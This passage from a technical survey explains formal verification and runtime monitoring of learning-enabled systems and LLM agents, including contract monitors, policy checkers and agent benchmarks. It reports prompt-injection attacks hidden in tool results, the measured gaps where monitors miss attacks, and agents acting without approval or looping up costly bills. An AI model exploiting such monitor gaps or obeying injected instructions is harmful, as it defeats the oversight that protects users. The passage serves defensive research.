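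Here the safety proof covers everything the policies might do, during and after training, provided the finite model of the environment is correct. But the shields don't make an agent take the initiative, so a runner could stay safe by never going near a door. Only the reward curves from test runs show whether the team learns to do its job.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a conventional controller uses the estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and may not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

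The network is too complex to analyse, so they analyse everything else and calculate what it would have to do. In their smallest model, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. The controller has three commands:

| Command | Estimates that lead to it (position, heading) |
|---|---|
| Go straight | (left, right), (centre, straight), (right, left) |
| Turn right | (left, left), (left, straight), (centre, left) |
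| Turn left | (right, right), (right, straight), (centre, right) |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the controller with a model of the aircraft's motion, and let the estimates be anything at all, however wrong.
2. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error.
3. Work backwards, and also mark any state from which the aircraft's next move leads to an error whatever the network does.
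4. Keep exactly those sequences of estimates that never lead to an error.

The result is the *weakest assumption*. If the assumption can refer to both the true states and the estimates, a network keeps the aircraft safe exactly when it satisfies the assumption, so no weaker requirement on the network would guarantee safety.

Suppose that the aircraft is on the right and heading right. It must turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would turn it too far. Three of the nine possible estimates lead to a left turn, so the network can mistake the position for the centre as long as it recognises that the aircraft is heading right. According to the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues report for one model of the network, the position and heading are both correct in this state only 31% of the time, but the estimate is safe 74% of the time.

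A program can test whether the network meets these conditions by checking, for each image with a known true position and heading, whether the network's estimate is one of the permitted ones. If the network passed for every image the camera could produce, the aircraft would be safe in the model. Tests can cover only some of those images, so the proof of safety on the taxiway still relies on the assumption that the network meets the conditions.

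### Checking the estimates during a run

During a real run the aircraft's true position is unknown, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculate an assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. A runtime monitor can check the estimates against this assumption and abort the run before the controller acts on an unsafe estimate. For the smallest model, which has three positions, the assumption has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and the aircraft. With 101 positions, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

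The seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and moves exactly as commanded. Each estimate from the network produces a known command, so the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from the commands without relying on the estimates being correct. The states also match the reachable combinations in all the larger models tested.

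With the monitor in place, the model aircraft never breaks either safety requirement, whatever the network outputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed this with a second model checker. The guarantee relies on aborts being safe. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitored system doesn't satisfy a proactive property such as "eventually reach the runway".

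### After retraining

Retraining changes a network's weights, so a proof about the old network no longer applies. In the small network above, the two terms could never both be zero, but they could be if retraining changed 1 − x to −1 − x. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) presents a method that stores such impossible cases and reuses them. This makes verification up to 1.9 times faster, but only for further questions about the same network.

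Another approach limits the retraining. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around the current weights in which every network meets a given specification. If an update would leave this region, they move it back inside. In their experiments, the specification is a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Since they measure accuracy on a finite sample, the guarantee for new data holds only with a certain probability.

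Contracts for separate events limit how much must be retested. If the rook learns a new way to press a plate, the knight's contracts stay the same. The knight's old tests are still sufficient if they covered every state in which the plate counts as pressed. If they covered only the squares where the rook used to stop, the new policy could leave the team in an untested situation.

The shields and the taxiing monitor don't depend on the weights at all, so their guarantees survive any retraining.

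### After a change in the surroundings

A network can also get worse without any change to its weights. Watson and colleagues divided the taxiing images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far during two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts in the centre and heading straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the figures are for the worst such start:

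| Light in the two periods | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

Pooling the images would overestimate the danger tenfold in bright light and greatly underestimate it in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because the model is simplified.

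They also give a rule for when nobody knows how the light will change. Suppose that from any acceptable start, each period causes an error with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends in a state acceptable for the next period. Then the probability of an error in k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, in whatever order bright and dark periods come. For TaxiNet they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306, which limits the probability of an error in five periods to 0.84, too high to be reassuring. The rule also does not cover fog unless somebody collects images of fog.

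The monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the light, so it would still hold in the dark, though there would be more aborts. An icy taxiway is more dangerous because the aircraft could slide away from the position the monitor has calculated. The monitor could then approve an estimate that sends the aircraft off the edge or reject one that is correct.

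## A language model agent checked against contracts as it runs

The monitor on the taxiing aircraft works without anyone understanding the neural network, because it checks each estimate before the controller uses it. The same approach suits agents in which a large language model chooses which software tools to call. Nobody can predict how the model will react to every text it might receive. The same request can lead to different calls on different runs, and some of the text may come from an attacker. A verifier therefore assumes that the model might output anything, and defines the property in terms of its tool calls.

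In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe ContrAgent, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each proposed call against a library of contracts. They justify checking calls by pointing out that a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it issues. The contracts contain nothing about the model, so a company can keep them when it switches to another model that uses the same tools.

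### From tool calls to formulas

ContrAgent's trace has one position for each action the agent takes. ContrAgent adds a tool's result to the record of the call, and a user's message updates the stored context. Neither gets its own position, so "next" in a formula means the agent's next action, however long that takes.

The formulas refer to the trace through predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that always give the same answer for the same record. Some of them are:

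| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| `Call(T)` | the agent calls tool T |
| `Num(T, f) ≤ c` | the number in field f of a call to T is at most c |
| `Cnt(T) ≤ c` | the agent has called T at most c times |
| `OutHas(T, p)` | the result of T contains the pattern p |
| `In(p)` | the text that the model receives contains the pattern p |
| `Match(f, k)` | field f equals the stored value k |

The first three predicates depend on the agent's own actions, while `OutHas` and `In` depend on its environment. A contract's assumption may use only predicates about the environment, but its guarantee may use both kinds.

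Because a session with an agent ends, Xiao and colleagues use temporal logic on finite traces. The operators are the familiar ones, but nothing comes after the last action, so "next p" is false there. "Eventually p" must come true before the session ends. "Always eventually p" is much weaker than on infinite traces, because it requires only that p hold at the last action. A designer who wants an agent to keep doing something during a session needs a different formula.

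A program can translate each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, in which every action leads to exactly one next state. The automaton reads the truth values of the predicates at each action and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. ContrAgent keeps its counters outside the automaton, which would otherwise need a separate state for every counter value.

### Two contracts for a refund agent

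Suppose that an agent handles refunds for a shop under two contracts. Neither has an assumption, and their guarantees are:

```
Approval:  (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund
Answer:    G (request → F answer)
```

The first contract forbids a refund without prior approval. Its second half allows sessions with neither an approval nor a refund. Without it, every session would have to include an approval, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. The second contract requires the agent to eventually answer every refund request.

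The automaton for Approval has three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "approved" if an approval comes first or to "broken" if a refund comes first, and then stays there. The automaton for Answer has two states, "nothing owed" and "answer owed", and an answer always leads from the second back to the first. So only Approval has a state, "broken", from which no continuation can satisfy the formula.

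During a session, ContrAgent gives each contract one of three verdicts:

- *Idle*: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- *Fail*: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- *Active*: neither has failed for good.

"For good" means that no continuation could put it right. An active contract may have an obligation still open, or the agent may already have done everything it requires. In the following session, the agent first tries to make a refund too early:

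| Action | What happens | Approval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer requests a refund, and the agent looks up the order | Active | Active, answer owed |
| 2 | The agent proposes a refund | Fail, so ContrAgent blocks the call | Active, answer owed |
| 2 (again) | The agent asks for approval and gets it | Active | Active, answer owed |
| 3 | The agent makes the refund | Active | Active, answer owed |
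| End | The session ends | Active | Fail |

ContrAgent evaluates a proposed call before the tool runs, so the early refund never moves money. It removes the blocked call from the trace and sends the model a message that names the contract and can suggest what to do first. Blocking calls this way enforces a safety property. Xiao and colleagues trace the method to Fred Schneider's 2000 work on monitors that stop a run at the first forbidden action.

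Answer is a response requirement, which the monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. At each of the three actions, a later answer could still have satisfied the formula. The breach is certain only when the session ends, and by then there is no call left to block. Before closing the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any requirements it hasn't met, but the model may not act on the reminder.

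A stricter formula helps only partly. If it requires the agent to send a confirmation as its very next action after a refund, ContrAgent can reject every other action, but the agent can still end the session right after the refund. That session violates the formula, even though the agent could have sent the confirmation instead of stopping. Even with this deadline, the requirement isn't a safety property, because the deadline counts only the agent's own actions and nothing forces the agent to take another.

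The two formulas are also looser than a shop would want. One approval permits any number of refunds, to anyone, and one answer counts as a response to every earlier request. The designer can add `Cnt(refund) ≤ 1`, or use `Match` to require that the refund go to the right account. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the contract sets a limit of $42, so it fails when the agent proposes a refund of $50, even after approval.

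### When the running and final verdicts agree

ContrAgent can also replay a recorded session and check the complete trace. The final verdict is idle if the trace violates the assumption, fail if it satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee, and active otherwise. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the complete trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property, the final verdict is fail exactly when the running verdict was fail at some point.

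The proof has two directions. If a trace violates a safety property, it has a prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the property. The assumption holds on the complete trace, so it can't have failed permanently by the end of that prefix, and the running verdict there is fail. Conversely, if a guarantee can no longer be satisfied at some point during the session, it is still violated at the end.

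Both conditions are necessary. Answer isn't a safety property, and in the session above its final verdict is fail even though its running verdict was never fail. To see why the assumption matters, suppose Approval assumes that the shop's customer database always returns valid data. Under a monitor that only records, the agent makes an unapproved refund at action 3, and the database returns invalid data at action 5. The running verdict at action 3 is fail, but the final verdict is idle because the assumption did not hold throughout. A blocking monitor would have stopped the refund at action 3, which is sensible because nobody could know then that the database would later return invalid data.

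The proposition is about exact verdicts. The software never reports a permanent failure that has not occurred, but it sometimes reports one later than an exact verdict would. To save time, it rewrites the formula after each action instead of building the whole automaton. The rewritten formula contains only what the rest of the session must satisfy, and the software reports a failure when this simplifies to "false". Suppose the remaining formula is "eventually send a receipt, and never send anything". No continuation can satisfy this, but the software may not report the failure until the agent sends something or the session ends.

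Xiao and colleagues call their contracts "a first step" towards composing the contracts of several agents. So far, ContrAgent checks each contract separately and tests whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied together. A composition rule would have to settle which verdict to give when the assumption and the guarantee both permanently fail at the same action. ContrAgent's verdict is idle, but Abadi and Lamport's stronger form of contract treats this as a breach, because the guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption.

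### Scores and delays on four benchmarks

SOPBench tests whether an agent follows a written procedure in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. Some tasks are allowed under the procedure and others are forbidden. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each area:

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
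| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The two methods that rely on a model's judgement also blocked many allowed tasks. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker model completed fewer allowed tasks under ContrAgent, 68% instead of 90%.

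These figures depend on what the contracts cover. In recorded sessions from 23 models, the same contracts caught only 75.1% of the unsafe sessions. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting the most influential predicate would raise this by just 0.3 percentage points, and they attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the contracts left out.

AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in tool results such as emails and tests whether the agent obeys them. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and counted an attack as stopped once a contract blocked a call. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A trained classifier let through only 7.95% of attacks, but the agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded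 tools let through 6.84% of attacks and matched ContrAgent on ordinary tasks, but it added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. ContrAgent's contracts took the legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed monitor would not have. Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, such as those that only changed what the agent wrote in its reply.

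R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, which must be classified as safe or unsafe. ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records found. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model as its judge, scored higher than all three.

The fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, normally checks only whether a customer-service task ends in the right state. Xiao and colleagues also checked 37 rules from the written policies. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it never did so without breaking a rule in at least one attempt. This result looks worse than it is, because nearly all its successful sessions broke the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its combined score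 for completing tasks and following the rules rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas. A deterministic checker gives trivial and serious rules the same weight unless somebody separates them.

ContrAgent also relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and on people to review the contracts that a language model helped write.

### Event-triggered rules and verified policy code

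Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use simpler rules, each with a triggering event, conditions to check and a reaction. One of them covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The agent has to ask the user before any transfer to somebody outside the family. With handwritten rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action in tests with a household robot, though the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a run of the code agent took 25.4 seconds on average. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable. They caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, and one rule banned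 all pouring, including watering a houseplant. An AgentSpec condition can examine the session so far, but its author has to program the history check, whereas ContrAgent derives it from a temporal formula.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the code that checks an agent's actions. A language model turns a request such as "no emails to addresses outside the company" into a Python function that allows or denies an action, together with conditions the function must meet. Nagini, a program verifier, then proves that the function meets those conditions. At run time, another language model reads the agent's output and fills in the function's inputs. If that model overlooks an outside address, the function can allow a forbidden email even though it has been verified. On Agent Security Bench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence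 and never with VeriGuard. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. A plain language model guard also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark can't show what the proof contributes.

The results also depended on the response to a violation. In the same tests, ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. When the agent was told which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, it completed 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks got through. Combining that message with a block on the offending tool call stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63.3% of tasks.

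Other systems differ in whether they can express an obligation that has yet to be met. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) checks constraints while the model is generating a call, and its rules can't refer to later calls, so they can't express "every request is eventually answered". *MENTOR* (2026) uses temporal logic on finite traces, as ContrAgent does. In its travel example, a distance check must come before a booking, and the requested booking must succeed before the session ends. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce requirements on LLM agents, though its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

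### Can a monitor make an agent take the initiative?

All of these monitors operate only after the agent proposes an action. They can remove an unauthorised action from its options, but they can't make the model propose a useful one.

An AgentSpec rule can block an action or carry out a fixed one. For example, a rule triggered when the agent finishes could send a standard reply to every customer still waiting. This would satisfy Answer, but the idea of replying would have come from the designer rather than the agent, and the reply might not help the customer.

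A timer can guarantee that the model at least gets a chance to act. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a conversation system that uses one timeline for future messages, times for reconsidering and a limit on silence, and later events can change this timeline. A verifier could prove that such a scheduler starts the model every hour, whatever the model does. The timer has the same role as the fact `pro-active` in the object-identification system, which made one agent look and ask, except that the designer of that system had also fixed what the agent would do next. With a timer, the next action depends on the model's output.

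Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, build on Wooldridge and Jennings and define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The search for something useful to do can start from a request already in progress, from an outside event, or from the agent's own periodic review. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that the system needs evidence that acting is worth more than waiting. "Eventually act" is therefore too weak, because an agent that interrupts constantly satisfies it. A better specification has two parts:

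```
Help:       G (need → F help)
Restraint:  G (help → need)
```

The predicate `need` is hard to define. For a narrow case, a designer can write a test, such as checking for a flight in the calendar and an expired passport in the files. No such test covers everything a person might want, so ContrAgent's method has nothing to evaluate in the general case. Benchmarks instead use labels that people write in advance or judgements made afterwards.

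*Anticipate and Learn* (2026) takes the first route and comes closest to a temporal specification. Each of its 200 fictional scenarios lists the user's needs in order, and some of these needs are labelled with the earlier ones after which an assistant could reasonably predict them. The labels give initiative a definite trigger, but only in scenarios that someone has already labelled.

### Scores for useful initiative

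An early benchmark, ProactiveBench, used 233 events from real computer use. In *Proactive Agent* (2024), the best model reached an F1 score of about 66%. Most models offered help when the user needed it, but also when the user didn't.

Later benchmarks include *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses logs of real computer work to test when and how an assistant should step in. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can still add something useful after the user has signalled that the task is complete. *π-Bench* (2026) hides some of the user's intentions in 100 longer tasks, and finds that completing a task and anticipating what the user wants are clearly different abilities.

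In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses from ten models that nobody had asked for help. Doing nothing counted as a response, and was acceptable when restraint was right. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time. Of the rejected responses, 61.20% came too early or went too far. The judges never faulted Qwen3.8-27B for failing to act, but it held back in only 0.38% of cases, and they accepted 55.13% of its responses.

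In one of their cases, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those words, and the judge accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge rejected the message as excessive. A contract that compares the text with the permitted phrase would have blocked the longer message, but it would not have led either model to consider sending a message in the first place.

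One reason scores like these aren't proofs is that a proven property has to hold on every run. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that watches a simulated phone user and proposes plans, which it carries out only if the user accepts. They ran each of 143 tasks four times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 42.0% of runs. It succeeded at least once in 60.8% of tasks but all four times in only 18.2%, and even those tasks could fail on a fifth run.

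The scores also depend on who judges. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software on simulated tasks lasting several days, and had language models rate how much a user would trust the agent. The ratings mostly followed the quality of the work. In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had been asking for approval acted without it, even though the results were correct. Trust rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to asking.

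People also disagree with one another. Pei and colleagues note that a borderline response may be useful to one user and intrusive to another, and that their judges had broadly similar backgrounds. They also reset the simulated world before each response, so their scores don't measure how a user would react to repeated interruptions in a day.

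## Several language model agents working together

ContrAgent checks an agent's calls while the agent runs. To prove in advance that every run is safe, a verifier needs a model of the whole system, including language models whose output nobody can predict. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a component that may output anything, inside a workflow with finitely many states.

### A workflow around unpredictable agents

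The workflow is ordinary software that may be waiting for a person, running a tool or writing to memory. Wherever the language model has to choose, the verifier's model contains a transition for every choice the workflow accepts. A property that holds on every path through the verifier's model therefore holds whatever the language model chooses.

Fang applies the idea to a single agent, but it works the same way for several. Suppose a writer and an editor, both language model agents, share a workflow. The writer can search, revise a draft or submit it, and the editor can return a submitted draft or approve it. The workflow accepts the command "publish" only for an approved draft, so neither agent can publish an unapproved draft through the workflow. Proving this only requires examining the workflow's transitions, so a company can replace either language model without repeating the proof.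 But if the writer also has a general tool for running code, it might publish without going through the workflow, and the proof doesn't cover that.

The proactive property "the system eventually publishes a draft" is false in this model, because a component that may output anything may never make the moves needed to publish. On one path the writer searches forever, and on another the editor returns every draft.

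A designer can still get a liveness property in two ways. The first is to assume that an editor with endless opportunities to approve a draft eventually approves one, but only tests can support that assumption. The second is to have the workflow limit the agents' choices. For example, it can accept only "submit" after 20 searches, and pass the draft to a person after the editor has returned it three times. Every run then leaves the loop between the two agents, but the draft may be worthless.

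Fang provides 23 templates for properties in temporal logic, covering memory, tools, outside services and contact with people. Two of them show how much depends on the exact formula:

```
G ¬(delete ∧ F email)
G (critical_action → a person confirms within the next k steps)
```

The first formula forbids any email after a deletion. In one of Fang's scenarios, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. The agent breaks the rule if it follows that order, but not if it sends the email first. Fang describes the violation as a lack of human approval between the two steps, but the formula doesn't mention approval, so asking for it wouldn't prevent the violation. The second formula is satisfied if the person confirms the action after the agent has carried it out. A separate template for high-risk tools does require approval beforehand.

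Fang's experiments didn't search every path through a workflow. They checked recorded traces of one agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo and 15 tools, in 15 invented scenarios. The results therefore measure how well each method detects violations, and prove nothing about other runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Catastrophic failures found |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVerify, complete trace after the run | 86.67% | 100% |
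| A contract for each action, ignoring earlier ones | 80.00% | 83.3% |
| Handwritten rules | 46.67% | 50.0% |
| AgentVerify, assume-guarantee version | 26.67% | 33.3% |
| Classifier trained on traces | 13.33% | 16.7% |
| AgentVerify, monitor during the run | 6.67% | 0% |

The top two methods differ by only one of the 15 scenarios. The monitor could have stopped the agent, but it found none of the catastrophic failures because they took more steps than its time limits covered. The analysis that found all of them did so only after it was too late to prevent them.

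The assume-guarantee version divides the agent into four parts: memory, tools, outside services and contact with people. It checks each part under handwritten assumptions about the others, and it missed 73% of the violations. A sound composition rule with true premises can't miss a violation of the property it proves. So either the real parts broke the assumptions or the properties didn't cover these violations, but Fang doesn't explain which.

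Other tools check the workflow itself. One is AgentProof, by Dantas and colleagues, which extracts the workflow graph from programs written with four common agent frameworks. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but the graph must be fixed in advance, and many agents plan as they go.

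### Following a request from agent to agent

Even if the plan isn't known in advance, a verifier can state properties that every plan must satisfy. In a common design, a host agent receives a user's request, divides it into sub-tasks, sends each one to another agent or a tool, and combines the results. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) mentions a framework with 17 temporal properties for such a host and 14 for the lifecycle of a sub-task.

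The main requirement is that every request eventually gets a response. One can prove it from six reactive properties:

1. After a request, the host eventually establishes what the user wants.
2. It then eventually makes a plan.
3. Once there is a plan, the host eventually sends out every sub-task in it.
4. Every sub-task sent out eventually produces a result.
5. Once all the results are in, the host eventually combines them.
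6. Once it has combined them, it eventually responds to the user.

The other agents guarantee property 4, and the host guarantees the rest. Property 1 may also depend on the user, since the host can't settle an ambiguous request if the user never answers its question.

Property 3 needs a separate argument because the host can send out a sub-task only when it has the results that the sub-task depends on. If the dependencies contain no cycle, at least one sub-task depends on no others, and the host can send it out immediately. Once its result arrives, at least one of the remaining sub-tasks has all the results it needs, and so on until none is left. If two sub-tasks each need the other's result, both wait forever, like Rushby's two processes that each wait for the other to output a 1.

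If a sub-task fails permanently, the sub-tasks that depend on it would wait forever, so the host has to cancel them. The host also has to limit retries, because a sub-task that fails and restarts without end never produces a result.

Properties that sound reasonable separately can also conflict. Suppose a designer requires both of these:

```
G (sending → the previous state was "ready")
G (retry_scheduled → the next state is "sending")
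```

When a retry is scheduled, the sub-task must be sent at the next step, but the first formula forbids sending it from the state "retry scheduled". A system can satisfy both formulas only by never scheduling a retry. To find this mistake, the verifier has to check that the properties can all hold in a run that includes a retry.

None of these properties concerns what the agents agree on. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, specifies how agents find each other and delegate tasks, but it doesn't make their negotiations fair or efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a program that checks every message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. In the electricity negotiation, such a program could reject a bid smaller than the customer's previous one.

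They also tested an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under these rules, no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. One language model bid its true value in all 30 trials. Another did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close to its true value. The item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

When agents' values for an item are far apart, bids close to those values are enough for the item to go to the agent who values it most. For example, if two agents value an item at 100 and 80 and bid 97 and 79, the first agent wins. But if they value it at 100 and 99 and bid 97 and 98, the second agent wins even though the first values the item more. The theorem about the auction is still correct, because it only identifies the best bid for an agent. Proving that the item always goes to the agent who values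 it most also requires assuming that agents choose their best bids. This assumption held for only one of the two models.

### A date that changes while an agent is writing

Agents also affect each other through shared data. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, gives the example of a travel system in which several agents read and change one record of a trip:

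| Step | Flight agent | Date in the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the date | 14 June |
| 2 | Starts drafting a booking | 14 June |
| 3 | Is still drafting | 21 June, because another agent has changed it for the user |
| 4 | Books a flight for 14 June | 21 June |

Each agent has acted correctly on the information it had. A separate proof about the flight agent would succeed if it assumed that the date does not change while the agent works. The proof about the greenhouse vent relied on the same kind of assumption and failed because a rule in another component could close the vent.

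Databases have long had to deal with such conflicts. Khan argues that language model agents make them harder to handle because a model may take seconds or minutes to write its output, and because some of its actions, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be undone.

Khan calls the fault in the example a *stale generation*. The system's log records what each operation read, when it read it, and what it later wrote. A detector can therefore find cases in which another agent changed a value between the reading and the writing. There are two main ways to prevent them:

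- *Locking*: the flight agent locks the record until it has finished, so the change to 21 June has to wait. The booking matches the record when the agent makes it, but somebody has to change it afterwards.
- *Checking before writing*: before the agent's action takes effect, the runtime (the software that runs the agents) checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it discards the draft, and the agent starts again with 21 June.

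Khan used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove that one runtime of each kind prevents all stale generations. A third runtime skips the check when an operation writes nothing to the shared record, so its guarantee holds only if every operation writes something. On one workload, Khan measured a 3% rate of stale generations that went undetected because of these skipped checks, and therefore recommends the runtime that always checks before writing.

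These proofs don't depend on what the agents write. The runtime's guarantee holds on its own, and a proof about the flight agent can then use it as a premise, as the proof about the weather service used the controller's first question. Khan's proofs also cover detectors for three other faults: an agent chooses a tool that has been removed since it last checked, an agent builds on a plan that another agent later retracts, or the outside effects of several actions occur in the wrong order.

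Preventing stale generations uses more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Checking before writing added about 8% in one workload, while locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without prevention, stale generations occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% in three workloads, but Khan designed the two extremes to produce those results, so they don't show how common the fault is in practice. Khan also reproduced a related fault, one update silently overwriting another, in deer-flow, a real agent application from ByteDance.

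The results assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input. Model outputs usually vary, but a runtime can enforce this assumption by recording and replaying them. The proofs also do not cover liveness. If the trip record keeps changing, an agent that must restart after each change may never book a flight.

### A budget that agents pass on

Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two of four agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, until a bill for $47,000 arrived. Each question was a reply to the one before, so both agents could have satisfied the reactive property "whenever a message arrives, eventually reply", but nothing required them to end the exchange.

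Their remedy is a contract that gives each agent a budget, for example of tokens. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget, and the parts may not add up to more than the whole. Suppose an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 for itself and hands out the rest:

```
Orchestrator uses at most    10,000
Researcher uses at most      40,000
Analyst uses at most         30,000
Reporter uses at most        20,000
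-----------------------------------
The system uses at most     100,000
```

This is a small compositional proof. Each line above the rule concerns one agent, and the conclusion follows by addition. If the researcher keeps 10,000 tokens and gives 15,000 to each of two helpers, the same argument applied to the researcher and its helpers proves the researcher's line. The agents can work in any order or at the same time. The proof isn't circular because no agent's limit depends on another's.

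The separate lines are hard to prove because the monitor can count the tokens a call has used only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's 50 trials with a three-agent team, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They still report no violations of the conservation rule, because they compare the total with the budgets handed out, not with the tokens used.

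If a single call can use 20,000 tokens, an agent that has used 39,999 of its 40,000 may start another call and finish having used 59,999. With four agents, the total could approach 180,000. A stricter monitor would allow a call only if the remaining budget covers the largest possible call. Some of the budget would then go unused, but each line of the proof would hold as long as the limit on a call applies to both the text the model reads and the text it writes.

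A token budget can also be used to prove that a conversation ends. If two agents share a strictly enforced budget of 50,000 tokens and every message uses at least 100, they can exchange at most 500 messages. The proof that the electricity company's announcements stop has the same form, with rewards in place of tokens.

Agents can end a conversation without completing the task. Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it for 70 programming problems. Limiting the agents to three rounds and 50,000 tokens, instead of six rounds with no token limit, reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9%, compared with 60.0% without the tighter limits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

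### Adding up the chances of failure

For many properties of a language model, the best available evidence is a success rate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. It divides an agent's safety checks into three layers, each relying on the guarantee of the one before.

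In one example, a robot in a care home has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. The operational layer checks the current situation and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls the robot's movements, such as stopping it when a resident enters the corridor.

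Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment requires all three layers because the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. But they also say that a single component has the layers implicitly if it performs the three checks in turn. Their argument therefore shows that the checks must happen at different times, but not that they need three separate components.

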